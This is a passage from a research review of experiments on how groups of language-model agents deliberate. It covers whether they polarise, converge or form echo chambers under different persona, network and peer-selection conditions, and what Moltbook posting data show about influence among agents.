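The four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3. They discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave its own rating. The shift is the average of these final ratings minus the starting average of 1.5. Liu and colleagues tested three models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B), each with eight combinations of wording for the agents' profiles and the situation. These 24 configurations also show how much the result depends on phrasing.

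The average shift was -0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between configurations. In 21 of the 24 groups, the final average lay between 1 and 2. So did 69% of the individual ratings, up from half at the start. Some of the agents at 0 and 3 had therefore moved inward, which looks like compromise. Ohagi's GPT-4 agents, by contrast, had often united at one end of the scale.

Liu and colleagues had first tried three spreads of starting ratings, with twelve runs each. None produced polarisation, including the two in which the agents started closer together. In the trial runs that started at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the group's position moved 0.58 points towards the centre. The researchers kept this spread because it left the ratings the most room to move either way.

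### Five rules that might change the result

The researchers then repeated each configuration with a one-sentence rule added to every agent's profile. They tested five rules, each based on something that might strengthen or weaken polarisation in people.

| Rule | What the added sentence told the agent | Expected effect on the shift | Change in the shift | Speaking turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
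| No added rule | | | | 2.5 |
| Persuasive arguments | It agrees more easily with arguments that are new to it | Increase | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Value expression | It prefers giving its real opinion to settling in the middle | Increase | +0.09 | 6.2 |
| Fact-or-opinion framing | The question is a matter of fact | Increase | -0.03 | 2.8 |
| Involvement | It cares about the question | Increase | -0.08 | 3.8 |
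| Conformity pressure | It does not want to hold the group up | Decrease | -0.23 | 2.3 |

Liu and colleagues call an effect established if its 90% interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero. Only conformity pressure met this standard, but persuasive arguments came close. The reported spread implies intervals of about -0.43 to -0.03 for conformity pressure and -0.02 to +0.40 for persuasive arguments. Even if none of the five rules had any effect, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one met the standard. The figures therefore don't justify concluding that conformity pressure matters and persuasive arguments don't. Even if the estimate for persuasive arguments is taken at face value, that rule would only have changed the average shift from -0.09 to about +0.10.

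#### What this implies for the human explanations

The persuasive arguments explanation depends on members hearing new arguments, but Liu and colleagues' rule only made agents more open to such arguments without supplying any. Agents running on the same model learned from the same text, so they may have little new to tell one another. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) gives some support for this. Groups of different models became more accurate by deliberating, but groups of clones of one model did not. A better test of the explanation would give each agent a different argument, as the leisure centre experiment did with people.

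None of the rules captures social comparison, the wish to be slightly ahead of the group in the direction it favours. The value expression rule comes closest because it removes some of the reluctance to stand out. Agents discussed two and a half times as much under this rule, but their ratings stayed close to the middle. Brauer and colleagues found that people became more extreme the more often they stated a view, and these results show no sign of that effect. However, the four agents took only 6.2 turns between them, or about one and a half each, while Brauer and colleagues' students stated a view up to six times.

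The conformity result is consistent with *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), which compared human and model groups choosing cards in a reasoning task and found that agents' revised answers followed their peers' answers more closely than people's did. But conformity alone should draw agents towards one another, not towards the midpoint of the scale. Part of the fall may come from rounding. If a group with an average of 1.5 settles on 1 because that is the nearest whole number everyone will accept, its average shifts by -0.5 even though nobody has argued for moderation.

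Telling agents that they cared about the question, or that it was a question of fact, made little difference to polarisation. Liu and colleagues had taken both ideas from the 1969 study and expected them to increase it.

### How much the null result rules out

An average near zero doesn't rule out a modest effect when the results vary this much. If we treat the 24 configurations as independent, the standard error is 0.56/√24, or about 0.11, and the 95% interval for the average shift runs from about -0.33 to +0.15. The French students moved outward by 0.28 and 0.48 on the same scale. Liu and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with an outward shift of up to about half the smaller human one, but a shift as large as the students' is unlikely under these conditions.

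A recent human experiment is closer in form to discussion between agents, because its participants also exchanged written messages. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, placed 1,173 Americans in groups of three to discuss a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. They measured the distance, from 0 to 3, between each person's answer and the middle of a seven-point scale. In groups whose members were all on one side, the average distance rose from 2.08 to 2.39. In groups with members on both sides, it did not change significantly (1.92 to 1.96).

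Li and colleagues' one-sided groups arose because recruits leaned heavily one way on two of the three policies, not through random assignment. After adjusting for topic, starting stance and demographics, the researchers still found that extremity rose by 0.23 points more in one-sided groups. People in these groups started further from the midpoint than Liu and colleagues' agents, so they had less room to move outward. A lack of room is therefore a poor explanation for the agents' result.

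#### The requirement to agree

The students in 1969 also had to reach agreement and still moved outward, so that requirement alone may not explain why the agents compromised. Agents also tend to agree without being asked. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, held 362 debates with no instruction to seek consensus. Most debates ended with the agents holding similar positions, and seven rounds brought them closer together than three.

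The requirement may matter more because it let the agents stop early. Liu and colleagues' groups averaged only 2.5 speaking turns, so in a typical run at least one of the four agents said nothing. If polarisation builds up as members hear more arguments for their own side, these discussions were probably too short to produce much of it. Their length is a more serious weakness than the size of the groups, since Li and colleagues found polarisation in groups of three people.

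#### Wording, models and the missing control

With one wording of the agents' profiles, the average shift was -0.44, about the size of the larger human shift but in the opposite direction. The overall average of -0.09 therefore depends on which wordings the researchers included. It may also depend on the models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, GPT-4.1 agents stayed on their assigned sides during discussion, while opposed camps of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 agents collapsed.

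The experiment also had no control condition without discussion, so it cannot show how much the agents would have moved on their own. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), agents across six models changed position about as much when they could not see one another's contributions as when they could. Having them restate their starting positions sharply reduced the movement. If Liu and colleagues' models lean towards the midpoint on the question, that lean could have cancelled an outward push from the other agents.

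### Firmer commitment, convergence and greater extremity

Discussion can also make agents more committed to their positions without making them more alike or more extreme. If the agents at 0, 1, 2 and 3 all keep their ratings but become harder to persuade, the group has neither converged nor polarised. One comparison of model groups with human groups found signs of firmer commitment, and another found convergence.

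#### Agents that dug in

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier set of foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o agents in place of people. Each agent had a persona based on a survey respondent, could speak or pass in each round, and gave a private answer at the end. In one task, the agents chose between a policy certain to save 200 of 600 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone.

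In one group of five, four agents leaned towards the certain option and one towards the gamble. Over seven rounds, the four went from tentative support to impatient calls to finalise the decision. The fifth kept looking for ways to make the gamble safer. It eventually accepted the group's choice but still picked the gamble in private. The researchers also saw in other transcripts that discussion strengthened agents' initial leanings but rarely changed their positions.

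The evidence for firmer commitment is only suggestive, because the researchers selected the transcripts and judged firmness from the agents' language, without a separate measure. The instructions also told agents to stay in character, which may be the only reason they didn't give way. Nor can a choice between two policies show whether agents became more extreme, because an agent that already preferred the certain option had no stronger version to choose.

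The groups ended up more united than human ones on some tasks but not others. Zhu and colleagues measured disagreement as the variance of the members' final answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for groups of equals.

| Task | Human groups | GPT-4o groups |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between the certain policy and the gamble | 0.130 | 0.203 |
| Judging whether an adversary acted with hostile intent | 0.037 | 0.021 |
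| Rating a trade proposal, given who wrote it | 0.042 | 0.013 |

Groups with a leader showed the same pattern. These figures cover only the 879 of 1,619 eligible comparisons in which every agent gave an answer that the researchers could code. Little disagreement at the end may also reflect little disagreement at the start, rather than convergence. In one transcript from the hostile-intent task, all five agents stressed uncertainty from their first messages.

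#### Agents that agreed too readily

Shao (2026) studied a puzzle with a correct answer in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. In the puzzle, participants choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule about the letters and numbers on them. Shao took 100 recorded human discussions and created an agent for each participant, which started with the answer that person had given before the discussion. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons before answering.

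Among the 45 groups in which every human participant posted, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% for agents in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. The comparison is limited to these groups because about a fifth of the people never posted. Counting their old answers as final lowered the human rate to 24% across all 100 groups.

Shao also ran the agents with their peers' messages hidden. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on seeing those messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, because the agents could usually solve the familiar puzzle alone.

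Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. Chat-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer in 32% of cases when agents could see their peers' messages, up from 4.7% when they couldn't. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern". Reasoning-mode groups still agreed almost every time, but 74% now agreed on a wrong answer.

These agents were much less committed to their starting answers than Zhu and colleagues' advisers. Only 34.6% of their final answers in chat mode, and 17.1% in reasoning mode, matched the ones they started with. A likely reason is that a model can work out an answer to a puzzle that conflicts with the one it was given. This is less of a problem with a foreign-policy persona. The puzzle also has no midpoint from which agents could move outward, so Shao's results are only about convergence.

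It is less clear whether agents also agree more than people on questions of opinion. When Shao used agents to replay five classroom discussions about AI in hiring, involving 20 students in total, the agents converged less than the students had. *DEBATE* (2025), which covers more groups and topics, found the opposite. In a sample of 20 four-member groups that human annotators checked, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.33 among agents and 0.11 among people.

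### Discussions that did move agents

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas either alone or through discussion in groups of two or three. Every model tested was more willing in groups to accept breaking a moral rule to increase overall welfare, although the shift for GPT-4.1 was significant only in groups of three. This would count as group polarisation only where the agents already leaned towards breaking the rule.

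In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of Republican agents and pairs of Democratic agents did not become more extreme when they debated among themselves, matching Taubenfeld and colleagues' finding. But when a neutral agent joined, the Republicans' attitudes intensified in debates on illegal immigration, and the Democrats' in debates on gun violence and abortion. On the persuasive arguments explanation, a neutral member should have had the opposite effect, since it makes the arguments less one-sided. Perhaps having someone to disagree with led the agents to keep more closely to their assigned roles. The study suggests that the neutral agent kept the Republicans closer to their expected positions.

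The clearest evidence against a general null result comes from much longer discussions. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds, without asking them to agree. The agents ran on three small open models. For comparison, the same agents wrote ten rounds of replies while reading only their own previous one. This is the stricter kind of no-discussion control, in which agents keep restating their case.

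Another model rated each reply on a seven-point scale, expressed here as -3 to +3. The agents started an average of 2.1 points from neutral. After ten rounds in a group, they averaged about 2.3, while the same agents working alone had fallen to 1.8. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still had a stance was on the same side. In 21 of these, all the agents finished at the same endpoint of the scale.

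However, Fadel and colleagues' groups were not like-minded at the start. Each had twelve agents on each side and one neutral agent. About half the agents were also told to give more weight to information that supported their beliefs. The agents working alone had this instruction too, but it may have more effect when there are other agents' arguments to favour or dismiss. The model that scored the replies tended to choose more extreme labels than a human reader did, although this affected both conditions.

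On average, the groups' variance had halved by about the third round. Many agents were therefore probably reading mostly one side's arguments for much of the discussion, and this may be when they became more extreme. They might instead have copied the wording of whichever side was winning. Starting all 25 agents on one side, with the same control, would help distinguish these explanations. It would also show whether Liu and colleagues' groups failed to polarise because they stopped after two or three messages, whereas each of Fadel and colleagues' groups produced 250.

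## What changes when agents hear only similar agents

Separating agents into like-minded clusters could create a disagreement among agents that had none. It could also preserve a disagreement that mixing the agents would have removed, or amplify one so that the clusters end up further apart than they began.

Suppose two clusters of agents start at -0.5 and +0.5 on a scale from -1 to +1. If both move to 0 when they mix but stay put when they are apart, separation has preserved the difference. If the separate clusters move to -0.8 and +0.8, separation may have amplified the difference, but only if the same agents would have moved less without hearing any others. A good experiment therefore compares agents that hear everyone, only similar peers, or nobody. The experiments so far give fairly good evidence that separation preserves differences in some models, and much weaker evidence that it amplifies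 them.

### Six models in the same discussion

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, by Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, comes closest to this design. Groups of ten agents spent 20 rounds considering whether governments should subsidise electric vehicles. All agents in a group ran on the same model, and each had a one-sentence persona and a starting opinion between -1 (against subsidies) and +1 (in favour).

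In each round, the agents wrote a statement and then filled in a questionnaire with three items that favoured subsidies and three that opposed them. An agent that agreed equally with all six would score 0, so a habit of saying yes could not pass for support. The researchers compared four conditions:

- **No peers.** Agents answered the questionnaire every round and could see their own recent answers, but they neither wrote statements nor read any.
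- **All peers.** Every agent read every statement.
- **Chosen peers.** Each agent named the peers it took seriously, going only by what they had written, and then heard only those.
- **Group labels.** Agents carried a label for the side they had started on, read a description of each group's position and gave their own group more weight. They could change labels.

The main measure is dispersion, the standard deviation of the ten opinions. It is 0 if all the agents agree and 1 if half of them sit at each end of the scale. The researchers also measured side retention, the share of agents that finished on the side of zero where they had started. Dispersion can fall even when every agent keeps its side. For example, if five agents move from +0.7 to +0.1 and the other five move from -0.7 to -0.1, dispersion falls from 0.7 to 0.1.

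#### Committed personas

For one set of runs, the researchers wrote five personas strongly in favour of subsidies, such as a climate scientist who sees them as a moral necessity, and five strongly against. They tested five models with and without peers. Without peers, every agent on every model kept its side for all 20 rounds.

| Model | Final dispersion, no peers | Final dispersion, all peers | Agents that kept their side, all peers |
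|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Claude Opus 5 agents gave up their original positions the most, moving by an average of 0.51 with peers and 0.26 without. Only 20% crossed to the opposite side. Another 20% also left their original side, so they presumably finished exactly on the midpoint. Most of this movement looks like a shift towards the middle rather than to the opposite view.

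The agents without peers did not change sides, which counts against the view that agents return to the model's own leaning regardless of who they talk to. But those agents also wrote nothing, and writing 20 statements might weaken a persona even if nobody replies. Coppolillo and colleagues found that agents stayed in character on questionnaires but lost their personas when they had to keep producing arguments. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues acknowledge that their control cannot separate the effect of writing from the effect of hearing peers.

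GPT-4.1 agents stayed in two camps, and the pro-subsidy camp's average rose from +0.67 to +0.91. This outward movement resembles group polarisation but seems to come from the model and its persona, because the agents ended up further apart when they heard no one (0.85) than when they heard everyone (0.75). If anything, hearing peers, half of whom were opponents, reduced the movement.

#### Choosing whom to hear

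To compare all four conditions, the researchers used milder personas whose starting opinions were spread evenly between -0.8 and +0.8. Dispersion started at 0.47, and the table shows where it ended, averaged over five runs with peers. The no-peers figures for all models except GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 5 come from subtracting the differences the researchers report, so they could be off by 0.01.

| Model | No peers | All peers | Chosen peers | Group labels |
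|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

GPT-4.1 agents clearly preferred to listen to peers with similar opinions. The peers they ignored were on average 0.49 further from their own opinion than the peers they listened to. This preference kept the two camps further apart than when agents heard everyone, but not as far apart as when they heard no one. For this model, there is no sign that listening to like-minded peers amplified the difference between the camps.

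Claude Sonnet 5 agents also preferred similar peers, though less strongly (0.33). Yet they finished slightly closer together with chosen peers than with all peers. The 0.05 difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that their preference kept the sides apart. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a weak preference (0.17), and the other three models had almost none.

Those figures are low partly because of how the measure works. An agent can prefer similar peers only while some peers are dissimilar, and in groups that converge quickly, peers soon differ little. The figures therefore do not show that Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol agents would ignore similarity in a population that stayed divided.

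Claude Opus 5 agents with mild personas ended up close together whether they heard everyone, only the peers they chose, or nobody, as the return view predicts. With committed personas, agents running the same model kept their positions when they heard nobody but moved away from them when they heard peers. How firmly an operator writes a persona may therefore affect whether peers or the model's own leaning has more influence.

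#### Group labels and a neutral start

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call group labels their strongest condition because dispersion among GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58. But dispersion rose to 0.60 when the agents had no peers, so the labels may only have prevented discussion from bringing them together. The effect of labels is easier to see in Claude Sonnet 5, where dispersion fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when agents were alone but stayed at 0.47 with labels. The condition combined labels, descriptions of each group and extra weight for one's own side, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

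In a separate test, all the agents started at exactly 0 with personas that favoured neither side. After 30 rounds, dispersion was about 0.03 whether agents heard everyone or chose their peers, and no population split. Populations with an initial spread did not polarise either under stronger versions of the pressure, such as letting each agent hear only the peer it found most convincing.

The models ranked similarly when the agents discussed a four-day working week. How firmly Claude Sonnet 5 resists convergence is less certain, because the researchers counted it among the models that moved towards consensus in tests with 20 agents and 40 rounds.

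### Networks with five levels of separation

Agents in that study chose which agents they interacted with, but Cau and colleagues, in their study with Failla and Rossetti, made that choice for them. They had 100 agents debate the statement that the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship. One group started at "strongly agree" and the other at "strongly disagree", the two ends of a seven-point scale. The agents ran on either Llama 3.2 3B or Gemma 3 4B, both very small models.

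The researchers grew each network one agent at a time. Each new agent was more likely to link to agents that already had many links, and a parameter h set its preference for its own group. Agents in its own group had a weight of h, and agents in the other group had a weight of 1 - h. At h = 0.75, a new agent was three times as likely to link to an agent in its own group as to an equally well-connected agent in the other. At h = 0 it linked only to the other group, at h = 0.5 it had no preference, and at h = 1 it linked only to its own group. In each of 100 iterations, every agent debated a random neighbour.

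With two groups of 50, Llama agents mostly moved to the "agree" side at every level except full separation (h = 1). The shift took about 20 iterations when most of their neighbours were opponents, and was slower and less even at h = 0.5 and 0.75. At h = 1, the extreme groups shrank more slowly and several opinions remained at the end. Gemma agents hardly moved at any level. About half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed from start to finish, even when they debated only opponents.

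The researchers then made the "strongly agree" group a minority of 30 or 10 agents. Llama populations still moved far towards agreement at h = 0. With 10 agents in the minority, opinions stayed mostly on the "disagree" side at intermediate values of h, and the "strongly disagree" majority persisted at h = 1. Gemma populations again barely changed.

Separation preserved starting views in the Llama populations, while the Gemma populations changed little even without it. The design cannot show whether separation also makes agents more extreme, because they all started at the ends of the scale. If a Gemma agent at "strongly disagree" rejected an opponent's argument, the rule for updating opinions would have moved it one step further away, but it was already at the last step. The results would therefore look the same whether agents hardened against every argument or ignored them all.

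#### Movement that the rule should have prevented

Some Llama agents moved away from the extremes at h = 1, although full separation should have kept every agent's opinion fixed. All members of a group started with the same opinion, and the published rule allows no change between agents that agree exactly. The researchers also report debates between agents on opposite sides at h = 1.

Cau and colleagues do not explain the movement, but either the network contained some links between the groups or the program did not quite follow the published rule. The procedure starts from a small connected network, which could have supplied such links if it included members of both groups. The results at h = 1 are poor evidence about like-minded agents, because the rule may explain why a population stayed stable and contact with opponents may explain why one changed. Comparing the other four levels is more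 informative, though the researchers generated only one network for each level, so its particular arrangement of links could have affected the result.

#### Showing agents their neighbours' views

In another set of runs, each agent also saw how opinions were distributed among its neighbours before it responded. This was enough to make Gemma agents change their opinions. When the groups were equal in size and agents had many neighbours who disagreed with them, the agents shifted towards agreement. When the groups were fully separated, the even split remained.

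In the groups of unequal size, Gemma agents appear to have followed the majority they could see rather than the majority in the whole population, as the conformity formula of De Marzo and colleagues would predict. With only 10 agents in favour and 90 opposed, support spread widely at h = 0, whereas at h = 0.25 and above the population stayed close to 90% opposed. At h = 0, the 90 opposed agents were linked only to the 10 in favour, so they saw unanimous support.

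Llama agents were less likely to follow the majority they saw. In the same 90 to 10 populations, they moved to "agree" at every level of h up to 0.75, even though most opposed agents at 0.75 must have seen mainly other opposed agents. A tendency to agree with the statement, which Cau and Pansanella had found in earlier experiments, probably outweighed the influence of that majority.

### Similar, random and opposing neighbours

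In *Decoding Echo Chambers* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues simulated a network of 50 GPT-4o-mini agents whose starting opinions were less extreme, spread evenly from -2 to +2. Each day for 30 days, each agent read its neighbours' opinions, summarised them in its memory and updated its own belief. The program showed an agent only neighbours whose beliefs were within 2 points of its own.

That definition of similar is loose, so the filter mainly kept strong opponents apart. An agent at 0 could hear everyone, an agent at +1 could hear everyone except those at -2, and even an agent at +2 could hear neutral neighbours.

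Wang and colleagues tested small-world networks, which have tight neighbourhoods with a few long-distance links; scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links; and random networks. The variance of beliefs rose in all three, by 0.58, 0.58 and 0.94 respectively. For comparison, an even spread over the five whole-number positions has a variance of 2, and an even split between the two ends has a variance of 4. Neighbours also became more alike, but in the random network they ended up disagreeing more in absolute terms, so the researchers did not count it as a clear echo chamber.

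*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, by Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, reran this simulation and only partly reproduced the original results. In the scale-free network, variance rose by 0.59, almost the same as in the original. The random network differed from the original, with variance rising by only 0.46, and in the small-world network disagreement between neighbours did not fall as it had before.

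The more useful part of the reproduction changed which neighbours an agent could read on the same scale-free network. Variance started at about 2.13 and the correlation between agents and their neighbours at about -0.20.

| Neighbours an agent could read | Final variance of beliefs | Final correlation with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 2.72 | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.43 | 0.45 |
| Opposing | 1.80 | 0.41 |

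Agents also drifted apart in their values when they read random neighbours, by about half as much as when they read similar ones. The population ended up closer together than it started only when agents read opponents. Reading similar agents therefore amplified a division that also grew without it. The study had no condition in which agents read nobody, so part of the growth under random exposure might have happened without any discussion.

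The correlation between neighbours rose by about as much in all three conditions, so the filter did not explain why they grew alike. Agents in every condition could read only their own neighbours, and that limit alone may have been enough to make them alike. A platform that stopped recommending similar posts could therefore make a population less divided and still leave it sorted into neighbourhoods whose members agree.

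Sarangi and colleagues also moved the agents to a Twitter-like platform, where the variance of their beliefs reached 2.99. It reached only 2.70 when the program stopped reminding agents of their own previous belief. Replacing similar neighbours with random ones lowered the variance by about as much. Without either the reminder or the elaborate memory, variance reached 2.39, rising less than a third as much as it had originally. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, beliefs still spread out, but neighbours did not become alike. An apparent echo chamber effect can therefore depend on the model and on how the program stores and repeats an agent's opinion.

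### Fewer links or more similar ones

Separated agents usually also hear fewer peers, which can slow convergence whether or not those peers are similar. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents in random networks reached a stronger consensus, and reached it faster, when the networks had more links.

Fadel and colleagues partly tested how clusters affect agents when the members are not chosen for similarity. Some of their networks consisted of tightly linked blocks with few links between them, but they did not assign agents to blocks by opinion. The type of network changed how often groups reached each kind of final state, but did not determine which one a group reached. The only clear difference was between networks that also had different numbers of links, so it may be due to the number of peers rather than their arrangement. Agents lost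 44% of their initial variance on average even when they read nobody, but in 98 of 108 runs across all three kinds of network, groups finished with less variance than the same agents alone. Dividing a population into blocks of mixed opinion therefore did not reliably preserve its variety.

Adding links between like-minded agents can also have a separating effect. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini agents formed two blocks with opposed opinions. Any two agents in different blocks had a 4% chance of a link, while the chance within a block was 10%, 50% or 100%. If the blocks are equally large, opponents make up roughly 29%, 7% or 4% of an agent's contacts. Polarisation developed differently at these three settings, although the number of links between the blocks was about the same. A standard model in which each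 agent averages its neighbours' opinions reached consensus at all three. The share of like-minded contacts can therefore matter even when an agent keeps all its contacts in the other block.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) argues instead that the choice of network hardly matters, because the model's own tendencies and the wording of the prompt drive the outcome. This fits the Gemma agents that did not see their neighbours' views well, but not the Llama agents in the same experiment, since the level of separation affected how fast and how far the Llama agents moved.

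A few agents that refuse to change can keep a population from agreeing even if nobody separates it, so lasting disagreement is not a reliable sign of separation. In the same paper, when 10% of the agents were stubborn, the rate at which populations reached consensus fell from 100% to 0% with Llama and from 91.4% to 9.9% with Mistral. The average opinion moved by at most 0.15.

### Agents with similar personalities

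Agents can also be similar in character without sharing an opinion. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports 991 simulations, most with 100 agents that posted, replied and chose whom to follow over 30 rounds. Each agent's prompt described its level of five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. One experiment changed only how much the agents' traits varied, and kept the average level of each trait the same. The agents discussed gun control and immigration, and the program regularly asked them in private to rate their opinions on a scale from -3 to +3.

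On Llama 3.1 8B, agents with nearly uniform personalities held much less varied opinions than those in the baseline population, and the variance fell from 1.26 to 0.49. Only about 4% of their replies went to someone on the opposite side, compared with 16.5% in the baseline, and more of their links stayed within one side. These populations converged but did not polarise, as their average distance from neutral fell slightly, from 1.30 to 1.18. Populations with more varied personalities held more varied opinions.

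The agents' similarity mattered more here than the platform's feed, which favoured posts by agents with similar opinions and could have explained the closed conversations. When Bin Tareaf removed that preference and repeated ten conditions, 33 of the 36 personality effects he compared kept the same direction.

Some of this effect may not come from agents influencing each other, because a model given nearly identical personas can produce nearly identical opinions before any agent has posted. The effect also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-14B, uniform populations again had less varied opinions, but the difference was about half as large. With Qwen2.5-7B, uniformity made almost no difference, and the more varied populations had less varied opinions than the baseline.

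One kind of uniformity did produce something close to group polarisation. When all the agents running on Llama 3.1 8B had highly agreeable personalities, their opinions became less varied and moved about 0.2 further from neutral on average. In one run on gun control, 98% of the agents finished on the same side. With Qwen2.5-14B, opinions instead moved slightly closer to neutral on average.

### Creating, preserving or amplifying a difference

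The evidence that separation can create a difference is weak. In the experiment by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, populations that started exactly neutral stayed neutral, even when agents chose their peers. Piao and colleagues' mostly neutral network did divide, but a fifth of its agents already leaned left or right, so agents had a difference to sort themselves by, and the prompts pushed them to take a side. Populations apparently need some initial disagreement to divide, though a small amount may be enough under such prompts.

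There is better evidence that like-minded groups preserve their members' views. This effect appears in GPT-4.1 agents that chose their peers, in Llama 3.2 3B agents whose networks limited contact with opponents, and in Gemma 3 4B agents once they could see their neighbours' views. It hardly appears in Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose agents converged even when they could choose whom to hear. However, those models had only mild personas in that test, and choosing peers is different from being in a cluster that an operator has closed off. Claude Opus 5 agents with committed personas kept their positions when alone but abandoned them among opponents, so keeping them away from opponents might well have preserved their views.

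Of these results, the best evidence for amplification is the larger spread among GPT-4o-mini agents that read similar neighbours. However, that experiment had no control group without discussion, which matters because GPT-4.1 agents moved outward with or without peers. A decisive test would compare closed clusters of moderate agents with matching agents that write the same number of statements alone.

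The choice of model mattered more than the choice of peers in the one experiment that varied both, which tested six models. When agents heard everyone, final dispersion ranged from 0.08 to 0.36 depending on the model. Letting agents choose their peers instead changed it by no more than 0.10 for any model. An operator could therefore change how separated teams behave more by swapping models than by changing which agents talk to each other.

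## Whether agent communities change their members or attract similar ones

In the simulations discussed so far, researchers assigned agents to groups or set the rules for how agents found one another. On public platforms where agents post and reply, the agents and their operators make those choices, and a community of similar agents can arise in several ways.

Suppose nearly all the agents in a forum about household budgets advise against borrowing money. They may have become more cautious by reading one another's posts (influence), or agents that were already cautious may have joined while others posted elsewhere or left (selection). Their operators may also have given them similar instructions, in which case each agent would give the same advice without reading the forum.

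| Why the members are alike | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| The community changed them | After joining, agents move towards the forum's view more than matching agents that stayed out |
| Similar agents joined | Agents already held the view before they first read the forum |
| Dissimilar agents left | Agents that stop posting held different views from those that stay |
| Operators gave similar instructions | Agents with the same instructions give the same advice when they post alone |

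Several of these explanations can be true at once, and an operator's instructions may also send an agent to a particular forum. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need each agent's instructions, a record of what it read, and posts it wrote before it joined. Even these might not be enough, because Shalizi and Thomas proved that influence and homophily are generally confounded in observational data, as *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes. Two linked agents may share an unrecorded trait, such as an instruction to write about tax returns in April, and then grow more alike in April without reading each other. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning agents with identical instructions to different forums. The platform studies had to work mainly from records of what agents posted.

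### Moltbook's first two weeks

Moltbook is a site similar to Reddit that opened to AI agents in late January 2026. People can watch but are not supposed to post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined whether taking part changed the agents, using about 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February.

The researchers measured semantic drift, a change in the content of an agent's posts. A small language model turned each post into a vector, a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content had vectors pointing in similar directions. The researchers then split the history of each agent with at least ten posts into an earlier and a later half, averaged the vectors in each half, and calculated

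drift = 1 - cosine similarity of the two averages

The cosine similarity is 1 if the averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. An agent that kept writing about the same things would therefore have a drift close to 0.

Drift was generally modest and was smaller among agents that posted more, but active agents are not necessarily more stable. An agent with ten posts has only five in each half, so the two averages can differ by chance even if it has not changed. The researchers acknowledge that small samples may contribute to the pattern.

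Each agent also changed in a direction nearly unrelated to the average change, and agents were as likely to move away from the platform's average content as towards it. The platform as a whole was therefore not making its agents more alike, but individual communities might have been. If agents in a cryptocurrency forum moved towards cryptocurrency and agents in a philosophy forum towards philosophy, their directions would be unrelated and few would approach the platform's average. A test for like-minded clusters would have to measure each agent's distance from its own community.

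Li, Li and Zhou also tested for influence more directly. For votes, they took an agent's posts ten at a time and checked whether the next ten were closer to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. For comments, they compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, to see whether its writing had moved closer to that post. The average change was about zero in both tests. Shuffling the votes, or substituting random posts from the same day, gave much the same results.

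These tests are good evidence that a single comment or a batch of votes has little lasting effect. They are weaker evidence about sustained contact, as in Piao and colleagues' simulations, where agents exchanged arguments every round. Contact on Moltbook was often slight. When the researchers published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential accounts or notable posts, only 15 received any comments. A few accounts may also have dominated the comment test, because two accounts wrote about 18% of all comments on the platform.

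#### Agents that moved away from their profiles

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found more change over Moltbook's first month. They compared agents' posts and comments with the persona descriptions on their profiles. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. These are running averages of everything an agent had written, so the similarity for the later posts and comments alone was probably below 0.476.

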